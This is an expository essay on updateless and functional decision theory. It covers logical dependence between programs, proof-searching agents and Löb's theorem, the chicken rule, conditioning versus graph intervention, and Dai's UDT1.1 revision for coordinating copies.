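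In the physical case, P's run goes from earlier steps to later ones, so the lamp comes on because S returned "press", and not the other way round. Logical relations in the general case have no such direction. If S and the distant program Q are equivalent, anyone can infer the output of either from the output of the other. Someone who accepts that the agent partly determines World2's result can therefore still ask why S should be said to determine what Q returns. Q's own code is enough to fix Q's output, and one could equally say that Q determines what S returns.

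Nesov's account doesn't need to answer this objection, because it defines control by what the agent can infer from its decision. The objector can reply that, on this definition, the agent that takes the opaque box has learned something about the prediction rather than brought it about, so "control" is a misleading word. Dai's agent would make the same choices whatever word we used. But the objector may add that those choices are wrong, because a rational agent should consider only what its act brings about. Pointing to the agent's larger winnings won't persuade someone who holds this view. Schwarz, a philosopher who has criticized functional decision theory, identifies the premise they would reject, which is that we should judge whether a pattern of behavior is rational by how good it is for the agent.

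### Two builders and a hidden dilemma

In World2 the agent knows that Q matches S. Without a stated relationship between two programs, it is much harder to decide how far one depends on the other. Dai and Yudkowsky disagreed about such a case in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

In Dai's scenario, Omega asks two people to design an AI each. Each AI faces some problems alone, such as Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, and then the two play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Neither AI can see the other's source code. Each designer's utility is their own AI's total score.

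Programs that cannot read each other's code lose the usual means of cooperating. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use the term open-source game theory for games between agents that can read each other's programs. They include human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. In a single open-source prisoner's dilemma, two programs can cooperate at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its own program alone. Earlier constructions required identical or nearly identical programs, but LaVictoire et al. (2014) found a natural class of agents that can cooperate without such coordination.

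Dai thought that it was not irrational for two people to defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, and that their AIs should then defect too. The designers' minds "aren't logically related", he wrote, so each designer can treat the other's choice as fixed and gain by building an AI that defects. But two AIs that use Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory would cooperate if each knew that the other used it. To build an AI that defects, a designer would have to choose a different theory or add an exception for this game. Dai disliked exceptions and looked for a decision rule that would make an AI defect here without one.

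Dai proposed that the AI do what its creator would want. The AI works out which output its creator would have entered for the current input, if the creator had had time to write a table with an entry for every possible input. If the creator follows causal decision theory, the AI would take one box in Newcomb's problem, as long as the prediction comes after the AI is written, and would defect in the prisoner's dilemma. When Yudkowsky asked Dai why he wanted the AIs to defect, Dai answered that he did not want them to, but thought it was inevitable under the rules of the game.

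Yudkowsky replied that Dai's argument contradicted itself. Dai was drawing one conclusion about every designer at once while maintaining that their decisions were independent. They were independent physically, Yudkowsky wrote, but logically they were "extremely dependent", because both designers were working out the same question about what it is smart to do. Dai objected that he was assuming a world in which agents can't know or guess each other's source code. Yudkowsky answered that Dai was guessing it every time he argued that the others would defect. (LaVictoire and colleagues trace a similar argument to Rapoport, who held in the 1960s that two agents who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate.)

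Yudkowsky also denied that his theory needed an exception. An agent that follows it cooperates only if its cooperation makes the other's sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs. Suppose each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 6 while the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other AI cooperates if this one does, and q the probability that it cooperates if this one defects. The expected payoff is 5p for cooperating and 6q + (1 − q) = 1 + 5q for defecting, so cooperating is better when p − q is more than 0.2. If Dai is right that the decisions are independent, p equals q and the AI defects without any exception in its code, but if the two AIs always decide alike, p is 1, q is 0, and the AI cooperates.

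Yudkowsky and Dai therefore disagree mainly about the size of p − q. Yudkowsky argued that if the first three encounters between AIs from different civilizations all ended in mutual cooperation, Dai would expect the fourth to end that way too. No physical link would explain the pattern, so Yudkowsky concluded that the link must be logical, as it is when people in distant galaxies factorize 123,456 and get the same answer. But three cases of cooperation would be evidence that AIs in general tend to cooperate, which raises p and q together. They would not show that another AI would have defected if this one had.

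The dependence could also hold between the AIs but not between their designers. Two AIs may know that they use the same theory, so that p − q is close to 1 for them. A designer who secretly adds an exception could then get 6 instead of 5, if the other AI doesn't suspect it. Yudkowsky answered that an agent using his theory would take this possibility into account and defect if the other designer had probably thought of adding an exception and expected to get away with it. But the designers are then in a prisoner's dilemma themselves, which raises the original question of how much their decisions depend on each other.

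Two minds need not be identical for their decisions to depend on each other. Soares argues in *Notes on can you control the past* that cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma requires a second instance of one's decision algorithm, which is much smaller than one's whole mind. A complete copy in the same surroundings would draw the same doodle on a notepad, but two designers who would draw different doodles might still choose between cooperating and defecting by the same steps.

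To show that defectors would do better, Dai imagined a designer whose brain injury makes him defect without realizing it but leaves his skill at building AIs intact. If everyone else builds AIs that cooperate, his AI takes advantage of them all. Yudkowsky granted this was possible, but only if such injuries were rare and nobody could predict them. If designers could foresee an advantage in defecting, others would foresee it too, and their AIs would defect in return. Another commenter said the injured man was merely lucky, and that nobody could copy his success by injuring himself on purpose, because choosing the injury would be a decision to defect.

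Dai then restated his position in eleven steps. He argued that timeless decision theory could not have evolved, so few designers in the universe probably follow it. In a group where enough members are known to follow it, those members should cooperate with everyone in the group. The required share rises with the damage the remaining defectors can do, and is close to 100% if a single defector could use its gains to take over everything. AIs that follow the theory will therefore cooperate in some games but not others, and will do worse than AIs that always defect. Yudkowsky agreed with steps three to nine, including this last claim.

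With the payoffs above, suppose a fraction r of possible opponents follow the same theory and will do whatever this AI does, while the rest always defect. The AI then gets an average of 5r if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it should cooperate if r is more than 0.2. But an AI that always defects averages 6r + (1 − r) = 1 + 5r, which is 1 more than the cooperators get. At r = 0.5, the cooperators average 2.5 and the defectors average 3.5. If the cooperators all defected instead, they would still do worse, getting 1 each.

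Another example, posted on LessWrong that August, gives the defector a larger advantage. Omega has built two AIs that follow timeless decision theory, one to make paperclips and the other to make staples, and asks you to design a third. Omega's AIs read your AI's code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play, and neither knows which opponent it has. If you submit an AI that follows causal decision theory, each of Omega's AIs, when picked, has a 50% chance of facing the other. Its expected payoff is 2.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. Your AI defects and gets 6 whenever Omega picks it. A reply pointed out that Omega's AIs could try to deter you by defecting whenever you submit such an AI.

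Yudkowsky expected agents with many different starting points to converge on his theory. Dai doubted this for an agent that always defects. Unless it can give others trustworthy evidence that it has changed its code, they must treat it the same way whether or not it has changed, so by its own standards it gains nothing by becoming more cooperative. Yudkowsky agreed that a purely causal agent would not fully adopt his theory, because it would change only how it responds to those who see its code after the change. He thought humans were different because they already feel some pull toward taking one box.

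Dai also tried to describe the problem formally, for a universe where nobody can prove what their source code is. In some species, everyone finds Yudkowsky's intuition obvious, and they build AIs that follow his theory. In others, everyone finds Dai's intuition obvious, and their AIs defect. In the rest, including humans, opinions differ, and some individuals have no strong intuition or prefer to decide by a formal method. Dai counted the LessWrong participants among these individuals. Their decision is linked only to the decisions of others like them and to AIs that might predict what such people do. If they are rare, cooperating would do little to make anyone else cooperate, so they should build AIs that defect.

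He soon weakened this conclusion. Intuitions also come from computations in the brain, and these unconscious computations may resemble the reasoning of people who decide by a formal method. The decisions of people who use a formal method would then be correlated, though imperfectly, with those of many more designers. By then he had also conceded that two human players might cooperate, although he thought it unlikely. Dai asked whether anyone could make sense of such problems before there was a good formal theory of logical correlation.

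## Computing what follows from an output

Dai's agent compares outputs by the histories that would go with each, but a deterministic S returns only one output. In World2, where S takes the opaque box, "if S returns 2, World2 returns 1,000" describes an impossible case. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible because it contradicts a mathematical fact. S still uses the statement, since it takes the opaque box only after comparing 1,000,000 with 1,000. The mathematical intuition M is supposed to supply such comparisons, but Dai did not say how. Later writers have tried using proofs, conditional probabilities, and graphs of the dependencies between algorithms.

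### Searching for proofs

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, replaced M with a search for proofs. His agent has its own source code and that of the world program, and it works as follows:

1. Go through all proofs up to some maximum length in a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.
2. Keep every proof of a statement of the form "if S() = a, then World() = u", where a is an action and u is a payoff.
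3. When the search ends, return the action that goes with the highest u.

World1, the constant program for Newcomb's problem, adds the contents of the opaque box to any extra $1,000 from the other box. If S() = 1, the opaque box holds 1,000,000 and the extra is 0, which proves "if S() = 1, then World1() = 1,000,000". If S() = 2, the opaque box holds 0 and the extra is 1,000, which proves "if S() = 2, then World1() = 1,000". The agent therefore returns 1. Neither proof uses S's source code. If the predictor runs a different program Q, the agent also has to prove that Q() = S(), but nobody has to identify Q for it in advance.

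In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so "If 7 is even, World1 returns 12" is true. If the agent could prove that it does not return 2, it could therefore also prove that returning 2 yields five billion. Slepnev answers that the agent would then return 2 for that payoff, and the theory would have proved a falsehood. One of his readers wrote out the argument, supposing that S returns 1 and that the theory proves two different payoffs for returning 2. The theory then proves that S does not return 2, and from that it proves every payoff for 2, including payoffs above 1,000,000. But S would then have returned 2, which contradicts the supposition that it returns 1.

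The agent cannot use this argument to work out its own choice beforehand, because it would have to prove that its theory is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

The argument also assumes that the search runs long enough to reach the absurdly high payoffs. The programmer picks the length limit, and nothing in the world program determines what it should be. An agent could do without a limit by stopping at the first payoff it proves for each action, but then it might stop at a misleading one.

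### How an agent proves its way to $5

Suppose the agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. The world program returns 5 if S returns 5, and 10 if S returns 10. *Embedded Agency* gives an agent that looks sensible and takes the $5. Lightly reworded, it is:

```
program S():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of
      "if S() = 5 then World() = x, and
       if S() = 10 then World() = y"
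    if some proof has x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

If the search is long enough, it always finds a proof with x greater than y, even though one would expect it to find none and the agent to fall back on 10. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a theory proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. A theory can therefore prove this implication only for statements P that it can prove anyway.

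Let P be the statement "if S() = 5 then World() = 5, and if S() = 10 then World() = 0". The argument runs:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's long search then finds a proof with x greater than y, since 5 is greater than 0, and S returns 5.
3. The world program returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. S does not return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
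5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The theory can check steps 1 to 4 from the source code, so it proves this sentence.
6. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and returns 5.

The agent never relies on a false statement, so thinking for longer would not reveal a mistake. "If S() = 10 then World() = 0" is true because S returns 5, and S returns 5 because it has proved that statement.

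This agent treats the two actions unequally, since 10 is its default. An agent that looks for any proofs about the two payoffs, starting with the shortest, takes the $10, because the honest proofs are very short. But if someone rewrites the world program in an equivalent but more convoluted form, the honest proofs get longer while the misleading ones hardly do, so the shortest proof may be a misleading one.

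In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out exactly when a simple agent makes this error. His agent tries the possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and stores the first one it can prove. He shows that the stored payoff is always either the true one or the first one tried. Suppose the search for the $5 action starts with a payoff of 5. If the search for the $10 action starts with 0, the agent stores 0 for it and takes the $5. If that search starts with 10, the agent takes the $10.

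The misleading proof depends on the agent's knowledge of its own search order. To get from "a proof exists" to "I will act on that proof", the theory has to prove that the agent does not find the honest proof first. Benson-Tilsen also proves that when the agent knows only the possible actions and payoffs, the only kind of search that guarantees the best result is one that starts, for every action, with the highest possible payoff.

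Soares and Fallenstein's version of the agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. They apply it to a blackmailer who has the agent's original source code and a virus that would cost the agent $150 million. The agent can stop the virus by paying $100 million, and the blackmailer will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The agent starts with 0 and finds no proof that paying leads to it, because the blackmailer releases the virus if the agent would pay. It then finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, since the program the blackmailer examines would refuse too. The agent therefore refuses without considering the other outcomes.

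### Contradicting proofs about one's own choice

Nesov found a more direct repair in 2011. The agent first checks whether its theory proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. People call this "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built the rule into this procedure:

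1. If the theory proves that S() is not a, for any action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, find for every action a payoff u such that the theory proves "if S() = a, then World() = u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff.

The agent needs a halting oracle because an ordinary search can find a proof but cannot generally establish that there isn't one.

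In the choice between $5 and $10, suppose the theory proves "if S() = 10, then World() = 0". It also proves "if S() = 10, then World() = 10", directly from the code of the world program. Together these imply that S() is not 10. The agent would then return 10 at step 1, so the theory would have proved a falsehood. This never happens if the theory is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Each action therefore has exactly one provable payoff, and the agent takes the $10. By the same reasoning, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with an exact copy of itself.

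*A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) replaces the oracle with two ordinary searches. The agent first looks for proofs until it has proved a payoff for every action. If the longest of these proofs has length L, it then looks for proofs that it will not take some action, up to a much greater length such as 10^L.

Another way to avoid the oracle is to write the agent in provability logic, a modal logic with a symbol for "it is provable that". LaVictoire and colleagues used this logic for agents in the prisoner's dilemma, and Benja Fallenstein and others later used it for updateless agents. When a problem consists only of claims about provability, one can solve it by hand, level by level. At each level, a statement counts as provable if it is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so everything counts as provable there. Each statement's truth value eventually stops changing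 from one level to the next, and that final value is the real answer, provided the theory is sound.

Consider an agent that checks the outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome tries the $5 action before the $10 action:

| Level | "If 5, then payoff 10" counts as provable | "If 10, then payoff 10" counts as provable | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | 5 |
| 1 | no, because it is false at level 0 | yes | 10 |
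| 2 and above | no | yes | 10 |

The agent takes the $10. A statement is really provable only if it holds at every level, and "S() = 10" fails at level 0, so the theory cannot prove what the agent will do. The same calculation for the faulty agent gives 5 at every level, as Löb's theorem implies.

Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfactory that the chicken rule seems to make the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he does not know whether an agent able to edit its code would keep the rule. The method also stops working when some action has no provable payoff, which can happen if the world involves chance or contains other agents searching for proofs about this one.

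An agent also cannot use the method to evaluate a different program's options. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider a program that always returns Low. The actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. The theory proves that the program never returns Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the search tries Med before High, it names Med as the program's best action. The program cannot contradict the proof, because it does not choose by searching for proofs. One could object that a program with one fixed output has no options to evaluate. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complicated an algorithm must be before we call it an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count.

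### Conditioning on the output

An agent that relies on proofs cannot use a connection that it finds likely but has not proved. Dai's M assigns probabilities for this reason, and he prefers to obtain them by conditioning, which he considers simpler than the graphs of functional decision theory. As Benson-Tilsen describes Dai's theory, the agent conditions on the statement that its algorithm follows a certain policy, then calculates the expected utility. Evidential decision theory similarly conditions on statements about acts. Because a statement about what an algorithm does is mathematical, the agent needs probabilities for mathematical claims it has neither proved nor disproved.

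Suppose S suspects, without proof, that the predictor's program Q returns the same output as S:

| | Q returns 1 | Q returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| S returns 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| S returns 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Given that S returns 1, the probability that Q returns 1 is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, so taking only the opaque box is worth $900,000. Given that S returns 2, the probability that Q returns 1 is 0.1, so taking both boxes is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. S therefore takes only the opaque box. The calculation uses how strongly the two outputs are correlated, so S can do it without establishing what Q is.

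Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is the best-developed way to obtain such probabilities. It works like a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the statement's probability. The traders are all the strategies that a reasonably fast program could follow. A logical inductor revises its prices each day so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If a trader could profit forever from a pattern in the prices, such as overpriced claims about the digits of π, the prices must eventually change to remove the pattern.

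Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can do this. The prices settle over time, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. They can also become accurate about a series of statements long before anyone could prove each one. But the guarantees are for the long run and give no time by which any particular price will be right. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use.

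Logical induction also doesn't determine what would follow from an output the agent never returns. A bet on World2's result "if S returns 2" is called off when S returns 1, so no trader can profit by correcting a bad price. Once the agent is certain it will not return 2, the conditional probability is undefined.

If the agent is slightly uncertain about what it will do, the conditional probabilities are defined, but they can still lead it to choose the worse action. Suppose a robot can go left for 5 units or right for 10, and it is almost certain that it will go left. It would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and such damage would reduce its payoff by 100 units. Given that it goes right, it expects 10 − 100 = −90, so it goes left every time. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, an agent that considers the better action would even pay to be reset.

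Checking M for accuracy does not remove the problem either. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* imagined a world program that returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An M that assigned 99% probability to each of the statements "if S() = 1, the world returns 1" and "if S() = 2, the world returns 5" would lead the agent to choose action 2. Both statements would then be true, the first because S never returns 1. Slepnev concluded that a mathematical intuition can be both entirely truthful and evil.

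One remedy is to make the agent explore by sometimes taking a random action, so that it learns the real results. *Embedded Agency* objects that an action taken unpredictably can have different results from the same action taken consistently. For example, an applicant for a security guard job might get away with one random theft because the interviewer could not foresee it, but the interviewer would detect a settled habit of stealing.

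The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem. Suppose S normally takes both boxes but takes only the opaque one 1% of the time, and the predictor's copy of S explores independently. When S happens to take one box, the copy has probably returned "both", so one-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so S learns to keep taking both boxes. If S and its copy used the same random numbers, one-boxing would be worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. When a reader proposed adding a random element to Slepnev's 2011 agent, Slepnev objected that the copies would need to share their randomness, which he thought unrealistic in cases like the prisoner's dilemma.

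Löb's theorem also causes trouble for conditioning. In the Troll Bridge problem, crossing a bridge is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and falling is worth −10. A troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses as a result of inconsistent reasoning. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to a fall but crosses anyway. It must then have also proved something incompatible, so its reasoning is inconsistent and the troll destroys the bridge. Hence, if "crossing leads to a fall" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. A consistent agent therefore doesn't cross, even though the bridge would have held. The argument applies to conditional probabilities as long as they agree with what the agent has proved.

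*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* starts from a betting argument for conditioning. If an agent's expectations about what would happen differ from its conditional expectations, a bookmaker can offer it bets that lose money overall. To avoid this, the post suggests letting the two differ only in hypothetical situations such as Troll Bridge, and keeping them equal in situations that really occur. According to the post, nobody has yet constructed an agent that does this.

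### Intervening on a graph

Functional decision theory borrows a method from causal decision theory. A causal theorist can draw a graph with an arrow from each event to its effects, cut the arrows leading into the agent's act, set the act to each option in turn, and follow the effects. *Functional Decision Theory* applies this method to the output of the agent's algorithm instead of the act. The arrows must then include a relation that Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call "subjunctive dependence". Two physical systems that compute the same function subjunctively depend on it, so if the function's output were different, both would behave differently.

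Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 3, and the other gets 0. The graph has one node for the agent's algorithm and one for the chance event that decides whether the opponent copies the agent's action or does the opposite. Setting the algorithm to "cooperate" gives an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and setting it to "defect" gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates.

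Conditioning would give the same numbers here. The methods differ when an output is correlated with something it does not influence. *Operationalizing FDT* describes someone who has found a proof that they will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. If they burn the money, they will not die soon, so an agent that conditions on its output after learning of the proof burns it. An agent that intervenes keeps the $10, because the graph has no arrow from burning money to dying.

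To use the method, someone has to build the graph by deciding which physical processes run which algorithms and choosing a rule for how a change in one mathematical fact affects others. The effect of the agent's output is clear for a program that copies the agent 80% of the time, but much less clear for one that never refers to the agent and relies on a rough model of how such agents behave.

How an agent computes what follows from its output can determine whether it cooperates with a near-copy of itself. Levinstein and Soares have their agent cooperate with a twin that runs "a close approximation" of its algorithm, because a different output from one would mean a different output from the other. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that two real agents would run similar but distinct algorithms, and that intervening on one function does not change the other. Functional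 decision theory would then defect, while an updateless agent that used conditional probabilities could still cooperate.

*Operationalizing FDT* tries to derive the graph instead of assuming it. Statisticians can often recover a causal graph from data by checking which variables become independent once the values of others are known. The same test could apply to mathematical facts if the agent has probabilities for them. But an agent that already knows the facts has no uncertainty about them, so it would have to return to an earlier state of ignorance. It might do this by using a logical inductor's earlier prices as its probabilities. Another proposal is to measure how much information the arguments for two facts share, which would not require the agent to forget anything.

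Even with the graph, intervening requires a further rule that discards what the agent knows about anything that depends on its output. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds someone stranded in a desert and takes them to town only if he predicts that they will pay him on arrival. A passenger who has reached town knows that the prediction was favorable, but in the graph "I am in town" depends on "my algorithm pays". If the passenger holds their arrival fixed when considering whether to pay, refusing saves the fare. This problem does not arise in a physical causal graph, because the effects of an act are still in the future. The final procedure in *Operationalizing FDT* still relies on intuition at one step, and more than one graph can fit the same pattern of dependence.

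### Whether counterpossibles have right answers

Some philosophers doubt that there is a correct answer against which to judge M or the graph. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, writes that "we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions". He points to how mathematicians use impossible suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. An agent that reasoned this way about an output it does not return could conclude that the second box would be empty, would contain a million, and would contain a round square.

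Schwarz adds that the agent's probabilities would become incoherent. The agent should remain certain of basic arithmetic while it considers an output, but basic arithmetic implies that the program does not return that output. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* repeats this objection. He also asks whether, when we suppose that an algorithm returns A for a problem where it actually returns B, we may still assume that its outputs for other problems are unchanged. If not, the theory may recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act elsewhere.

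Soares and Fallenstein advocated the approach, but they too wrote in 2015 that they knew of no formal method for evaluating counterpossibles that would suit decision theory. They still thought some such claims were meaningful. For example, most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, which means roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. If P turned out to equal NP, much of the encryption on the internet could fail. That conditional would still seem reasonable after a proof that P does not equal NP, although in strict logic anything would then follow from the supposition.

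Logical uncertainty partly answers the charge of incoherence. A logical inductor need not be certain of everything its axioms imply, so it can consider both possible outputs of a program it has not yet run. This does not help once the agent has worked out its output.

The chicken rule gives a stronger reply in the cases it covers. The difference between mathematical truth and provability does help for Slepnev's agent, although Schwarz says that it won't. If the theory is sound, it never proves that the agent will not take a given action, so adding "S() = 2" to the axioms produces no contradiction, even if S in fact returns 1. Nesov noted that the rule in this way yields a consistent theory of consequences for every action. In that theory the box has one definite content, and no round square follows. This requires an oracle, a sound theory and a provable payoff for each action, none of which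 is part of functional decision theory as Yudkowsky and Soares present it.

Consistency also does not guarantee that the consequences are the right ones. A commenter on Slepnev's first post observed that the argument establishes what the agent will get from the action it takes, but not what it would have got from another action. The commenter saw no clear meaning for the latter claim apart from its role in the algorithm. *Embedded Agency* considers the possibility that counterfactuals are subjective, with no correct ones. Even then, we would still need to explain how people reliably take the $10, because nobody can yet specify in general how they compare it with the $5.

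Schwarz proposes avoiding impossible suppositions. The agent could suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses A, which is an ordinary possibility, since other agents do choose A. This works if the problem says how the predictor responds to each kind of agent. But if a distant program Q happens to match S, one still has to decide whether supposing that a different kind of agent faces the boxes should also change what Q returns.

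### Making the policy a parameter

Functional decision theory looks much simpler if one writes the environment as a program that takes the agent's policy as an argument:

```
program Newcomb(policy):
    opaque = 1,000,000 if policy() returns 1, otherwise 0
    extra = 1,000 if policy() returns 2, otherwise 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The agent runs the program with each policy and picks the policy with the highest result. "Always return 1" yields 1,000,000 and "always return 2" yields 1,000. Each run uses a different program, so the agent never has to suppose that a program returns something it does not. It also avoids the misleading proofs and needs no special operator for logical dependence. Two calls with the same argument must return the same output.

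This account of what a designer wants is hard to fault. A designer who is about to install a program at the boxes, and who knows that the predictor will run the same program, should compare programs this way. This comparison also provides a standard for judging faster methods.

But this method, like substituting actions at the calls that name S, works only if someone has already marked every place where the agent's choice matters. For World2, this means first replacing the call to Q with a call to `policy`. Benson-Tilsen considered searching over policies and agreed that it gives correct results when the world depends only on the agent's action. He kept the harder formulation because he wanted to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction.

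The searching program also differs from the policies it searches through. The predictor has examined the searching program, which is longer than "always return 1" and takes more time to run. A predictor that runs out of time on the search, or that treats programs differently according to their code, may not respond to the searching program as it would to the policy that program selects. The method therefore removes counterpossibles from problems in which every dependence is already marked and is on behavior alone. For other problems, M still has to find the dependence.

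### The methods compared

| Method | What it needs | What it gets right | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search with a length limit | Source code of S and the world, and a limit | Newcomb's problem, including disguised copies it can prove equivalent | Can act on a misleading proof and take $5 over $10 |
| Proof search with the chicken rule | A sound theory, and an oracle or a second, longer search | $5 and $10, Newcomb's problem, the dilemma with an exact copy | Actions with no provable payoff, other programs' options, Troll Bridge |
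| The agent in provability logic | A problem stated entirely in terms of provability | $5 and $10, with a calculation one can do by hand | Chance, limited computing time, connections that are only likely |
| Conditioning on the output | Probabilities for unsettled mathematical claims | Imperfect predictors and suspected copies | Outputs of probability zero, misleading correlations, Troll Bridge |
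| Intervening on a graph | A graph of logical dependence and a rule for following changes through it | Ignores correlations that the output does not influence | No agreed way to draw the graph, and disputed results for near-copies |
| Policy as a parameter | Every dependence on the agent already marked | Newcomb's problem and exact copies, without impossible suppositions | Does not find unmarked copies or predictors |

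## Choosing a single output or a whole policy

However M works, UDT1 uses it to choose only the output for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that an agent choosing each output this way would follow the best policy, because M takes into account how the agent's outputs for different inputs are related. In February 2010 he found a problem where this assumption fails.

### Two copies that must choose differently

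Omega tells you that it has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Both copies run S and want to maximize their combined winnings.

Suppose the input is "1". The value of returning A depends on what S returns for "2", so M has to connect the two outputs. Dai considers both possible connections:

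- Suppose S("1") = A implies S("2") = A. By symmetry, S("1") = B then implies S("2") = B. Both outputs score $0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. The other copy breaks the tie the same way, and they get nothing.
- Suppose S("1") = A implies S("2") = B. By symmetry, S("1") = B then implies S("2") = A. Both outputs score $20, so the agent might as well return A. The other copy reasons the same way and also returns A, so they get nothing, and M's prediction was false.

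Intermediate probabilities don't help. If M gives the same probability d that the letters differ whichever letter the agent returns, both outputs score 20d, so they still tie. If each copy could toss a coin, the letters would differ half the time and each copy would average $5. A programmer could write a tie-breaking rule that returns A for odd numbers and B for even ones. Each copy would then earn the full $10, but only because the programmer had chosen a policy by hand.

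Some of Dai's readers explained which letter they would pick for each number. Dai replied that the problem isn't hard for a person. He wanted to know whether an algorithm could find the answer by considering logical correlations alone, and he concluded that it could not.

The difficulty arises because the calls have different inputs. UDT1 already coordinates any number of calls with the same input, as a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle shows. A driver passes two exits that look identical and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second 0, and driving past both 2. If he assumes that he always exits, he must be at the first exit, and driving on would only bring him to the second, where he would exit and get 0, so he exits now. UDT1 chooses one output for both calls, so it compares always exiting, worth 1, with always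 driving on, worth 2, and drives on. In Dai's problem, S("1") and S("2") are separate mathematical facts, and UDT1 chooses only one of them at a time.

### UDT1.1

Dai's revision, UDT1.1, sets the input aside until the end. McAllister formalizes it with a set of policies that the agent might be following, for all it knows. The agent computes the expected utility of each policy f:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over every vector E

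The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total and returns f*(X), the output f* gives for the input X. The total doesn't depend on X, so an agent that remembers f* never has to repeat the calculation.

With two inputs and two outputs there are four policies:

| Policy | Output for "1" | Output for "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | A | A | $0 |
| f2 | B | B | $0 |
| f3 | A | B | $10 |
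| f4 | B | A | $10 |

The agent is indifferent between f3 and f4, so it breaks the tie with a fixed rule, such as taking the first in alphabetical order, which selects f3. The other copy has the same code, so it applies the same rule and also selects f3. Copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and each gets $10. Both copies have to use the same rule because if copy 1 followed f3 and copy 2 followed f4, both would return A.

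Dai's problem contains a tie, but UDT1.1 is also useful without one. Slepnev suggested a variant in which both copies prefer one of the two successful outcomes, for example because f3 pays each copy $12 and f4 pays each $10. UDT1.1 picks f3. The proof-searching version of UDT1 has no obvious proof that returning A for "1" leads to any particular payoff, because the payoff also depends on S("2").

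Whether an agent updates is a separate question from whether it chooses a whole policy. UDT1, for example, is updateless but chooses one output at a time. MacDermott and colleagues say that functional decision theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares published it, also selects only the output for the current observation, but for simplicity MacDermott and colleagues treat it as selecting a whole policy. Slepnev found it mystifying that functional decision theory had dropped Dai's improvement of choosing a whole policy.

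### McAllister's objection

McAllister argued that UDT1 can solve the problem without any revision, because its definition leaves M open. Write AB for the history in which copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B, and similarly for the other three. Total utility is 20 for AB and BA, and 0 for AA and BB. McAllister proposed an M with these values:

| Input | Output | History with probability 1 | Utility |
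|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | A | AB | 20 |
| "1" | B | BB | 0 |
| "2" | A | AA | 0 |
| "2" | B | AB | 20 |

Copy 1 compares 20 with 0 and returns A, while copy 2 compares 0 with 20 and returns B. McAllister added that these values make sense as predictions. If someone tampered with copy 1 so that it returned B, copy 2 would still return B, and the history would be BB, as in the second row.

Nesov called this cheating. McAllister had first decided what the copies should do and then written an M that led them to do it. Choosing M this way can make an agent do anything, including the worst thing available. For example, if we keep the first two rows but change the last two to BA and BB, copy 2 also returns A, and both copies get nothing.

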